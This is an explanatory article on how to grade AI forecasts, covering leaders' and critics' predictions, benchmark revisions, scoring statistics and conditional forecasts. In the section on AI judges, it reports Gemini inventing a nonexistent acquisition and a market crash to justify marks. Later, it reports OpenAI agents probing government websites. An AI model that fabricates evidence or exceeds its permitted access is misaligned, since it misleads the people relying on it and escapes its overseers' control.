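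Professional background doesn't seem to be the reason. Murphy and colleagues found only small, rarely statistically significant differences between LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. The AI Digest survey's respondents were self-selected and mostly expected a lot of AI progress. Such a group will do well in years when AI moves fast, just as the superforecasters did well on green technology that moved slowly. The group's success in forecasting 2025 benchmarks is some evidence that its members understand AI, but one year of results isn't enough to tell whether they succeeded through understanding or optimism.

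The date of a forecast can matter more than the forecaster's group. Among the AI Digest respondents, the median for FrontierMath rose by about 40 points after o3 was announced, while LEAP's experts and the public were 25 points apart on the same benchmark for 2030. The comparison is rough because different people answered before and after o3, though they were recruited the same way. An expert who answered in early December 2024 could easily have done worse than a casual follower of AI news who answered in January.

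The AI Digest respondents underestimated revenue by almost half despite their optimism about AI, and LEAP's superforecasters also underestimated it, so choosing different respondents wouldn't have fixed these forecasts. Optimism about AI probably made forecasts of public concern worse. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. Epoch AI suggests that people forecast real-world effects less accurately than benchmarks partly because they have less good data to extrapolate from.

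Outdated starting values lowered the AI Digest forecasts for Cybench and revenue, and LEAP's forecasts for time horizons, although these groups otherwise had little in common. Survey organisers could reduce this problem by checking their figures on the day a survey opens and telling respondents about important updates while it runs, but they can't remove it, because AI companies have unpublished results. Even perfect starting values would not have been enough, because forecasters also had to judge how fast progress would be. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the faster trend and the older one. The faster trend continued, so forecasts that hedged in this way were too low.

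## How have predictions by company leaders, sceptics and analysts been scored?

Most of the best-known predictions that AI company leaders made for 2025 missed their deadlines. Sceptics did better that year, partly because some of their predictions were safe. One long-running annual review has been right about half the time, by its own grading. Few of these people gave probabilities, and they never answered the same set of questions. Graders therefore have to choose which remarks to grade and interpret what each one meant, and either choice can change the result.

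### Ninety per cent of which code?

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, spoke about AI and jobs at the Council on Foreign Relations. He described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He added that AI "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months, though programmers would still decide what to build and how to design it. The 90% prediction therefore had until 10 September 2025 to come true.

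Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant, but he was talking about programming in general, and reporters took him to mean all code. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, wrote of "all the code produced", and The Information described the forecast the same way when it revisited it after six months. Amodei later defended the forecast on narrower grounds, telling Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked if he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly".

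*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, checked the claim roughly seven months after the forecast. Redwood based its estimates partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff.

| What counts as "the code" | AI's share after about seven months | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All professional software | No estimate, but lower than at Anthropic | Clear miss |
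| Code merged into Anthropic's shared codebases | About 50% | Miss |
| Merged code on a minority of Anthropic's teams | About 90% | Hit |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Closer to 90% than to 50% | Possible hit |

The first row gives the fairest reading, because it is what Amodei's audience heard and he was talking about programmers' jobs in general. By that standard he was clearly wrong. If he meant Anthropic's merged code, he was still wrong, but perhaps not by much. Redwood expected the AI-written share of that code to reach 90% between December 2025 and June 2026, 9 to 15 months after the forecast.

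Redwood also estimated the missing probability, interpreting "three to six months" as a median of 4.5 months and about a 65% chance of success within six. That would give Amodei a Brier score of 0.42 at the deadline. Redwood's analyst, who had expected a miss, claimed an advantage of a little over one bit. A one-bit advantage means assigning twice as much probability to the actual outcome, for example 70% to a miss compared with Amodei's implied 35%. Both scores depend on Redwood's guess of 65%.

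Even if the forecast had come true, it would also have meant less than it seemed to. Redwood guessed that engineers whose AI writes 90% of their code are less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. One reader disagreed, arguing that developers at good companies are responsible for the quality of what they merge. That reader would have been surprised by a gain of less than fourfold. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, marked the forecast false, partly on the grounds that the number of lines isn't a relevant measure. That seems too harsh, since a share of "the code" naturally means a share of the lines.

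The twelve-month claim is harder to mark wrong because Amodei said "may". A photo caption in Fore's article omitted that word, reporting him as saying that AI would be writing all code within a year. A technology blogger saved the prediction to revisit on its first anniversary, expecting to laugh at it, but concluded in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) that Amodei was wrong only in being "too facile".

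### Musk, Altman and the 6-to-18-month rule

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, guessed in April 2024 that AI would be "smarter than any one human" by "probably around the end of next year". Marcus (2025) quotes the remark in *Review of past predictions*. Taylor grades it "mostly false" and notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. In 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but agents still struggled with simple websites. Musk was nevertheless wrong under any ordinary meaning of "smarter than any human". In 2025 he made a stronger forecast, saying that AI "smarter than any human at anything" might arrive that year and, if not, would arrive "next year for sure", which means by the end of 2026.

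Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, raised the prospect of AI agents joining the workforce in 2025. He didn't specify how many agents or which jobs would count. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport argues that this didn't happen. His explanation is that no other kind of work got an equivalent of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. He describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending fourteen minutes trying to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Agents that do paid programming work have joined one part of the workforce, but Altman's prediction failed as a claim about work in general.

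Todd concluded in October 2026 that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. He wrote that if they said something would happen in six months, assuming 6 to 18 months would have worked pretty well. His rule multiplies their timelines by one to three, so it can be applied to longer forecasts too.

| Claim | Leader's timeline | Latest date under Todd's rule | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
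| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | 3–6 months | September 2026 | Fits Redwood's estimate for Anthropic's merged code, but not shown for all code |
| Eric Schmidt, former head of Google: world-class AI mathematicians | One year, from July 2025 | July 2028 | Strong results after about 14 months, if mathematicians confirm them |
| Altman: agents join the workforce | By the end of 2025 | About the end of 2027 | Programming only, as of 2025 |
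| Musk: AI smarter than any one human | About 20 months | About April 2029 | Missed the original date |

The rule does well on the two narrower technical claims, provided that Amodei meant Anthropic's code. It hasn't yet been tested on the other two, because tripling a long timeline adds years before anyone can show the rule is wrong. It also hasn't been tested on Anthropic's 2025 forecast that AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Tripling that timeline moves the date to about 2031.

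In Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Admits Getting AI's Timeline Wrong*, Altman says his errors were mostly about the economy. He recalls expecting GPT-4 to disrupt software businesses very quickly in 2023. "We've all been too ambitious on timelines," he says, and he blames the economy's inertia. Todd's rule may therefore work better for predictions about what AI can do than for predictions about how businesses will use it.

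### What Marcus got right

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably AI's best-known critic, publishes lists of dated predictions. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. One was that no AI system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, which runs to the end of 2027. It is the only one of the twelve forecasts about 2025 on Taylor's list that Taylor marks correct without qualification.

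Some of Marcus's correct predictions were very safe. He said that artificial general intelligence would not arrive in 2025, when forecasters in Metaculus' *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts* put the chance that it would at 4%. A 4% forecast has a Brier score of 0.0016, barely worse than the perfect score of 0 that Marcus would get for being certain.

Marcus's prediction in March 2024 that GPT-5 wouldn't appear that year, or would disappoint, was much bolder. In January 2024 a prediction market had put the chance of a release before 2025 at 76%. GPT-5 wasn't released by then, so the market's forecast gets a Brier score of 0.58. Marcus deserves credit for this prediction, although he attached it to a broader claim that there would be "no massive advance".

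That broader claim was one of seven predictions Marcus made for 2024. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) judged all seven to be about right, with a possible caveat for OpenAI's o3. A critic Marcus asked to grade them gave him 3.25 out of 7.

| Marcus's prediction for 2024 | Critic's mark | The critic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 models at GPT-4's level | 0.35 | There were more than 20 |
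| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | Reasoning models were a massive advance |
| Price wars | 1 | Competition on price was strong |
| Very little moat, or lasting advantage, for anyone | 0.8 | Mostly true, but the leading companies kept their places |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 | Clearly true |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Companies everywhere were trying to adopt AI |
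| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | 0.1 | Nvidia's profits were huge |

Marcus called the grading uncharitable. He had explicitly named GPT-5 as a yardstick but got no credit when it did not appear. He also objected that companies trying AI had not necessarily adopted it. He is right on both points, but the first earns him only partial credit because the reasoning models that arrived in 2024 count against "no massive advance". The number of models was outside the range he predicted. A fair total is probably between four and five, which the critic also thought defensible, though with some stretching at the upper end.

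Marcus has done worse when predicting what AI would remain unable to do. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat contra Marcus on AI scaling*, later versions of GPT soon fixed most of the flaws on his lists. Marcus accepted that newer models were more likely to get any given example right, but denied that this solved the underlying problem. Unlike the examples, that claim can't be graded until someone defines a test for the underlying problem. He also called Schmidt's forecast about mathematics "pure fantasy", which looks like a bad error if the results of September and October 2026 hold up.

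*Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026) covers a much larger set of 2,218 testable claims, taken from the 474 posts Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022. Claude and ChatGPT scored the claims against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. Marcus was right more often than wrong on the claims that could be checked, and did best on specific technical criticisms. But many of those criticisms describe existing systems, so the result is weaker evidence of his ability to predict future ones.

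### Brooks and "no earlier than"

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel in January 2018, and has reviewed them every year since. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) opens with a saying he credits to a retired admiral, that nothing is ever as good or as bad as it first seems.

Many of Brooks's predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, the reverse of a company leader's deadline. If he says that a technology will come no earlier than 2030, he can be proved wrong only if it comes sooner, and he looks better with every year that it doesn't. He would still be right if it came in 2060, 30 years after his date. A fair comparison with Musk or Amodei would also need a latest date, which Brooks gives for some of his predictions.

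### An annual review grades itself

The investor Nathan Benaich publishes the State of AI Report, which grades its own predictions. The State of AI Report (2026) lists 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses among the 69 predictions graded since 2018. The latest batch did worse than usual, with two hits, five partials and three misses. Its success rate was 20% counting only full hits, or 45% with half credit for partials.

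Some of those partial grades are generous. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives half credit for a prediction that the US Supreme Court would strike down an executive order by President Trump banning state AI laws. Trump issued an order against such laws, but the court did not strike it down. An older prediction was that small image-recognition models would match the best ImageNet score with a tenth of the parameters. The report counts it as a hit, although the model it cites scored 89.53% against 90.88% and had about a fifth of the parameters.

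The report says it never edits a prediction's wording after publication. But a note beside another hit, about AI companies and chip makers, says the 2024 edition broadened the wording to "acquires or builds". Counting this prediction and the ImageNet one as misses would lower the share of full hits only from 48% to 45%. Readers can find such problems only because the report publishes every prediction with a reason for its grade.

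The forecasters argue that 50% is the wrong benchmark because most of their predictions concern unlikely events. Many do, but some of their correct predictions were that little would change. They predicted that Nvidia's challengers would not meaningfully weaken its position, and that global AI governance would make limited progress beyond voluntary commitments. In 2019 they predicted that no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles in a year, and the leader, Waymo, drove 1.45 million.

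The forecasters did best at predicting what companies would do, scoring 75% with half credit in an analysis of the reports up to 2024. They did worst on investment and geopolitics, scoring 38% on each, but each topic had only four predictions. They attribute many of their misses to timing. In 2018, for example, they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become part of the US–China trade war within a year. This had not happened by 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to US export controls.

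### Two essays that looked years ahead

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021, before ChatGPT existed and four years before *AI 2027*. Astral Codex Ten said in April 2025 that he "got it all right", then listed three errors. He expected the US to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't materialise. The two dates he got wrong were too late, whereas the company leaders' were too early.

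This praise comes from Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. He didn't go through the essay claim by claim, and he wrote too early to judge the last year and a half it covers. The essay still looks impressive, but many people wrote about AI's future in 2021, and readers are more likely to remember an essay whose predictions came true.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. A scorecard for its second anniversary graded eight of its predictions and found three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The three on track were that AI would outpace college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026, that effective compute (which combines more computing power with better algorithms) would grow about tenfold a year, and that investment would accelerate towards a trillion dollars.

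One prediction was that open-source models would fade and leave US companies with a lasting lead. The grader marked it wrong because the best Chinese open models were only about three to six months behind. One reader thought this was too strict, since heavy investment in the leading companies suggested that their advantage was real. The grader kept the verdict, but had said in advance that a gap of more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row would reverse it.

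The scorecard gave no credit for revenue, which in spring 2026 was well short of the essay's figure of about $100 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that level by July, so this judgement was soon out of date if their combined revenue is the right measure. The essay's most important prediction, and the one that made it famous, was AGI by 2027. That was still open, so having three of eight predictions on track is little evidence of whether Aschenbrenner was right about it.

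### How the choice of claims decides who looks accurate

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five, one as a hit and four as misses. The misses came from Amodei on code, Musk on superhuman AI, Altman on agents and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton on radiologists, who all expected too much too soon. By contrast, most of the forecasts that Todd graded were too low.

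The Ledger and Todd can both be right because they graded different claims. Predictions become famous when they are dramatic, and a dramatic prediction with a short deadline usually fails by being too early. Taylor also notes that people who make notable short-range predictions tend to be those who expect AI to be impressive. Todd's examples were mostly answers to survey questions about benchmarks and revenue, which rose quickly. The Ledger counts AI's gold-medal result at the mathematics olympiad as a hit for the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had bet on it, but the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had thought it very unlikely. If the Ledger had included their forecast, it would have had at least one miss for predicting too little progress.

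Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) includes only failed predictions, one from each of 23 people. All but one were too early. The list can illustrate how predictions fail, but it can't be used to estimate how often they fail because it leaves out the successful ones.

A grader can also choose which part of a claim to check. Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training for the job. The Ledger tests whether AI displaced radiologists, and cites a 17.3% rise in their number in the US, from 30,723 to 36,024. The rise is strong evidence against his advice, but it doesn't measure whether AI reads scans better than people do. Hanania makes a similar distinction for the whole industry in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*. He thinks people who predicted rapid improvement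 in AI were right, but that the growth and job losses many of them also predicted have yet to appear. The industry's optimists will therefore score better than its sceptics when graded on benchmarks and worse when graded on economic effects.

One reader of Taylor's list suggested gathering every checkable prediction by about 100 prominent commentators and grading the predictions automatically. This would stop graders from picking the claims that suit them. The commentators would still choose what to predict in public, so comparing them would also require a record of how likely other people thought each event was at the time.

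## What can make a grade misleading?

A grade can be misleading even if the grader chooses claims fairly and uses a proper scoring rule, because it also depends on how the outcome is measured. The tests used to measure AI often change before forecasts about them resolve.

### When the test changes

Respondents to the AI Digest survey predicted scores on one version of OSWorld, the test of everyday computer tasks, but were graded on another, because its makers changed most of the tasks in July 2025. If the new tasks were easier, some of the rise from 24.5% to 72.6% wasn't progress. A grader could estimate how much by running one model on both versions. If it scored 50% on the old tasks and 56% on the new ones, about 6 points of the rise would come from the change in tasks.

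Benchmark makers also fix mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch AI released *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If each of those errors had caused the marking scheme to reject a correct answer, no system could have scored above 58% on the old version, and the 75% that LEAP's median expert predicted for 2030 would have been impossible. Some of the errors were probably less serious, but anyone comparing a forecast from 2025 with a score from late 2026 needs to know which version produced the score.

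Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified may be why the survey's respondents appear to have overestimated AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes an audit that OpenAI released in February 2026, covering 138 problems that models often failed. The audit found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. A system that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would therefore score about 84%, which is below the median respondent's forecast of 88%.

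The ceiling can't have been that strict, though, because Epoch AI put the error rate at only 5–10% and found that at least one model had solved 87% of the problems. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which may have helped them give the answer that a faulty test expected. Nobody has established whether the faults lowered scores more than the leaks raised them.

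Question writers can prevent later changes to a test from affecting a forecast's grade by specifying which version will be used, as Binksmith and his co-authors did when they limited Cybench to its tasks as of August 2024. Any errors in that version will remain, so the grader should also report the score on a corrected version if one exists.

Freezing how a question will be graded doesn't help if the measure it relies on disappears. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it rates while the survey's question about that rating was still open. If OpenAI had kept the category and left the rating unchanged, including the median forecast of 40% would have improved the average Brier score on the risk questions from 0.26 to 0.23. If it had raised the rating, the average would have worsened to 0.28. The organisers could still have graded the question if the criteria had included a fallback, such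 as a named outside test of persuasion.

### METR's changing tasks

Many forecasts use METR's time horizon, and METR changed the tasks used to measure it twice in 2026. In January, METR moved to a larger set. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of that revision, put the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, compared with seven months in METR's original estimate. The horizon grows about tenfold in a year at the faster rate and 3.3-fold at the slower one. According to the analysis, the faster rate could be an artefact of METR's choice of tasks, which cover only coding, a skill that AI companies work especially hard to improve.

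METR (2026) acknowledged that even the larger task set contained relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do, so an estimate of where those models start to fail depends on a handful of results. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it takes about 15 months to grow from 5 to 66 hours. A grader who relied on that measurement alone couldn't tell a correct forecast from one that was off by several months.

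METR's second revision came on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account from MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. A computer can check code or the answer to a mathematics problem more easily than it can check whether someone chose a good research direction, because success in research is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. AI companies train their models largely by rewarding success, which works best when a computer can check the result. Scores on checkable tasks may therefore rise much faster than the ability to do research.

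METR included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These tasks are closer to the work that forecasts of automated research are about, but they are harder to use for grading. A computer can mark the same code the same way a year later, whereas a new panel of researchers might be stricter or more lenient than the last. The longest tasks are also hard to time, because few people can spend weeks on one just to give METR a human benchmark.

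The revision also came six weeks before the deadline for LEAP's question about the longest 80% horizon that METR would measure by the end of 2026. Unless the criteria name a set of tasks, whoever resolves that question will have to choose one. The answer will also depend on METR's workload. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure a model some time after its release or skip it entirely. A low figure on 31 December could mean that AI progressed slowly or that METR hadn't yet measured the best model.

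Uplift is also becoming harder to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many programmers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on the time each task takes. Suppose a programmer needs 90 minutes for a task without AI. With three agents running at once, each task takes two hours, but all three finish together. Timing each task gives an uplift of 0.75, an apparent slowdown, while counting finished tasks gives 2.25.

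### One model, two scores

On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve in full. According to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and it can also manage how much of its earlier work the model can still see. The foundation uses the first harness for every company's models. The second used features that OpenAI had designed for this kind of memory management.

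Suppose a forecaster gave a 20% chance that some system would score at least 90% by the end of the year. The answer so far is No with the standard harness, and if that holds, the forecast's Brier score will be 0.04. With the other harness, the answer is already Yes, so the score is 0.64.

Which figure to use depends on what the forecast was about. The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, and a forecast about which company has the best model should be graded against that. A forecast about what AI systems can do should arguably be graded against 99.9%, if the extra features also help with other work, because customers buy the whole system.

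Keeping to one harness can also hide progress. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticises METR for not testing Claude Code or Codex, the tools through which many programmers use AI. It argues that much of the improvement in AI coding between April and December 2025 came from such tools rather than from better models. If so, METR's measurements missed part of the improvement that programmers noticed, and forecasts that looked too high on METR's scale may have been more accurate than they appeared.

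A grade can also depend on who runs the test. A question about whether o3 would reach 20% on FrontierMath would resolve Yes on OpenAI's figure of 24% and No on Epoch AI's, which never exceeded about 18.7%. Companies can choose the harness and how much computing power to use, and they have a commercial reason to publish their best result. A question's criteria should therefore specify the tester, the harness and the number of attempts.

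A time horizon also depends on whose working times set the scale. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR used a small and biased sample of people. If they took twice as long as other experts would, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time wouldn't change. This kind of error therefore affects grades of a predicted level more than grades of a predicted growth rate. Witkin also thinks the tasks are unrealistic, and cites METR's own list of differences from real work. For example, few of the tasks penalize mistakes, and none involves working with other agents.

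Measuring real work brings back the problem of changing tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the company's agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. If staff gave agents equal numbers of those two kinds of task, the success rate would be 52%. If staff then learned what agents were good at and made 70% of the tasks monitoring, the rate would rise to 63% with no improvement in the AI. A grader can avoid this by calculating the rate for each type of work and combining the rates with fixed weights.

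### How much do ten questions tell?

Unexpectedly fast progress in AI tends to raise many scores at once, so a forecaster who is wrong about one benchmark is likely to be wrong about others in the same direction. If every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, then n questions carry about as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As an illustration, take ten questions and a correlation of 0.3. The divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the ten questions are worth about 2.7 independent ones. More questions of the same kind barely help. A hundred are worth 3.3, and no number of them can be worth more than 1/0.3, which is also about 3.3.

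All five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey were meant to track skills useful for AI research. Epoch AI notes that models' results on them are quite strongly correlated, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying ability. If the correlation between forecasting errors were 0.3, the five benchmarks would count as 2.3 independent questions, and if it were 0.8, they would count as 1.2. The survey's 421 respondents don't increase the number of independent questions, because they all forecast the same five outcomes.

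Independent questions also have to be numerous to reveal a modest difference in skill. Suppose a grader has two sets of forecasts on the same questions and wants to know whether one is better by 0.03 on the Brier scale. The grader takes the difference between the two scores on each question, and these differences have a standard deviation of 0.2. The number of questions needed is

((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.2 ÷ 0.03)² ≈ 350.

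The 1.96 sets the risk of seeing a difference where none exists at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference of that size (the test's power) at 80%. This is also an illustration, because the standard deviation varies between question sets. If the questions came in batches of ten with a correlation of 0.3 within each batch, the grader would need 3.7 times as many questions, or about 1,300.

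On the same assumptions, the 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.09 or more. Many comparisons between AI forecasters therefore can't separate skill from luck, and a finding of "no significant difference" is only weak evidence that the forecasters are equally skilled. Organisers can learn more from the same number of questions by spreading them over subjects and years. For example, ten questions on chips, laws, hiring, revenue and test scores are more informative than ten on coding benchmarks.

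### Who decides what came true?

Many predictions, even carefully defined ones, need someone to judge whether they came true. In the AI Digest survey, resolving the weapons question as Yes instead of ambiguous was enough to make the median forecasts on risk score worse than answering 50% every time.

Forecasters who grade themselves know what they meant, but they also want to have been right. One safeguard is to make each judgement before seeing what it implies. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's forecasters wrote that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views when choosing numbers for their model. They had tried to choose the numbers before looking at the resulting dates, except that Lifland saw results from a simplified version before setting his numbers for uplift. Graders could similarly agree on weights and rules for partial credit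 before anyone looks up the outcomes.

Independent judges don't have their reputations at stake in a forecast, but they can disagree sharply with its author, as Marcus's critic did about his predictions for 2024. Grades from two independent judges working separately would have shown how much of that disagreement came from Marcus's stake and how much from his vague wording.

An outside judge may also depend on the company it is judging. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a partial remedy. Anthropic could remove confidential material, but METR kept the right to disclose any removals and whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust. METR adds that much of the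 hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second judge would be most useful. Zvi points out that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, so their findings probably didn't just reflect their expectations. Anthropic has since promised six METR staff access similar to an employee's, but Mother Jones considers this arrangement far less independent than the one bank examiners have.

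AI models can grade forecasts inexpensively and without career incentives to skew the grades. *AI predictions 2025 report card*, from the newsletter Dan's Media & AI Sandwich, gives marks out of ten from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the writer's 16 predictions for 2025, along with his own marks.

| Judge | Overall mark | Average of the 16 marks | Average distance from the writer's marks |
|---|---|---|---|
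| ChatGPT | 6 | 6.1 | 0.8 |
| Claude | 6.8 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| Gemini | 8 | 7.9 | 1.9 |
| The writer | 6.8 | 6.1 | – |

Gemini based some of its high marks on events that never happened. The writer had predicted that Microsoft or Amazon would buy a major AI start-up. Gemini gave him ten out of ten, citing Microsoft's $9.5 billion purchase of Synapse AI, a company that doesn't exist. It also justified a nine for another prediction with an invented market crash. When he challenged it, Gemini replied that its search results had stopped in August and that it had made up the rest of the year. Without those two predictions, its marks still averaged a point higher than his.

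ChatGPT and Claude did much better, but their agreement with the writer is weaker evidence than it looks, because he set his marks while commenting on theirs and several times adopted Claude's. His overall mark of 6.8 also equals Claude's and is higher than the average of his 16 marks. A proper test would have people and models mark the same predictions separately, using more than one person's list. Until someone does that, a model's verdict is only as reliable as the evidence it cites, and a person has to check that the evidence is real. This also applies to the 2,218 claims by Marcus that Claude and ChatGPT scored, where checking every verdict by hand would take weeks.

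### Forecasts that come with a condition

Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast when AI milestones will arrive if progress is as fast as technically feasible. It was unclear whether its earlier forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns. The group's documentation implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had assumed there wouldn't be any. A forecast from April and one from August may therefore be based on different conditions, and a difference between them doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's view of the technology changed.

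AI companies have already slowed down on purpose. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some reinforcement-learning training for two weeks, and according to *Path to Astra* it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites.

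On a strict reading, these pauses mean that the August condition has already failed, so nobody can ever grade the forecasts attached to it. In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This forecast has a looser condition, that there is "no substantial deliberate slowdown". A two-week pause at one company presumably isn't substantial, but an open-ended pause at the leading company might be, and the wording doesn't settle which pauses count.

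A condition like this makes the forecast easier to confirm than to refute. The forecasters were right if the milestone arrives in 2027 despite some pauses, but they can blame the pauses if it doesn't. The shorter the pause, the less delay it can explain. A company that stops training for six weeks may lose more than six weeks, because it also loses the results that its next run would have built on, but such a pause is a poor explanation for a delay of two years. Competitors can also keep training while one company pauses.

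Throwing out every forecast whose condition failed would also bias the grades. OpenAI paused because its models had become dangerous enough to need better safeguards, so pauses are more likely when AI is improving quickly. If graders kept only the forecasts for periods without a pause, they would tend to keep the slower periods, and forecasters who had expected fast progress would look worse than they should.

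Zvi notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that pacing or a pause, whether companies agree on it or governments impose it, would lengthen these timelines. Forecasters can account for this by giving separate probabilities with and without a slowdown. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 70% chance by the end of 2027 without a substantial slowdown and 30% with one, and thinks there is a 60% chance of no slowdown. The overall probability is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%, which a grader can score whether or not a slowdown happens. The forecaster would also have to define a substantial slowdown in advance, for example as a halt of more than 60 days in training the leading company's most capable model.

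## What does an early grade say about a long-range forecast?

A forecast about a distant date can't be fully graded until then, but each year that passes tests a small part of it. Suppose forecaster A gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and forecaster B gives it 2%. If it doesn't arrive by then, the evidence favours B by about 1.2 to 1, because B gave that outcome a 98% chance and A gave it 80%. If it does arrive, the evidence favours A by 10 to 1.

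Someone who initially thought A and B equally likely to be right would be 55% confident in B if the milestone didn't arrive, and 91% confident in A if it did. A year without the milestone is weak evidence because both forecasters expected that.

Suppose A and B repeat the same probabilities every year. If the milestone doesn't arrive, it takes 12 years for the evidence to favour B by ten to one. If A is right, there is a 59% chance that the milestone arrives within four years, and the evidence would then favour A by at least five to one. People who expect late dates therefore have to wait much longer for a convincing grade, even when they are right.

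In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a question like this about whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. If Bostrom doesn't affirm it, the evidence will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 after eight years. If he does, it will favour the experts by nine to one.

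Two forecasters with very different medians may also agree about the near future. One could have a median of 2033 and the other a median of 2060, while both give the milestone a 3% chance of arriving by the end of 2026. Their 2026 forecasts would then get the same grade whether or not the milestone arrived by that date.

### Stretching a scenario to fit its pace

*AI 2027* depicts a takeoff, from full automation of coding to superintelligence, during 2027. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project adjusted those dates using its estimate that progress so far had moved at 65% of the scenario's speed. If that pace continued, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

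The scenario came out in April 2025, and its takeoff begins about 21 months after publication and ends about 33 months after publication. Dividing both by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months. The group's other ways of averaging the same grades gave paces from 58% to 84%, a range that shifts the projected arrival of superintelligence by a year and a half.

| Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
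|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| 65% | December 2027 | July 2029 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

In August the group repeated the exercise for coding alone. It projected full automation in mid-2027 at a pace of 75%, and in early 2028 at 60%.

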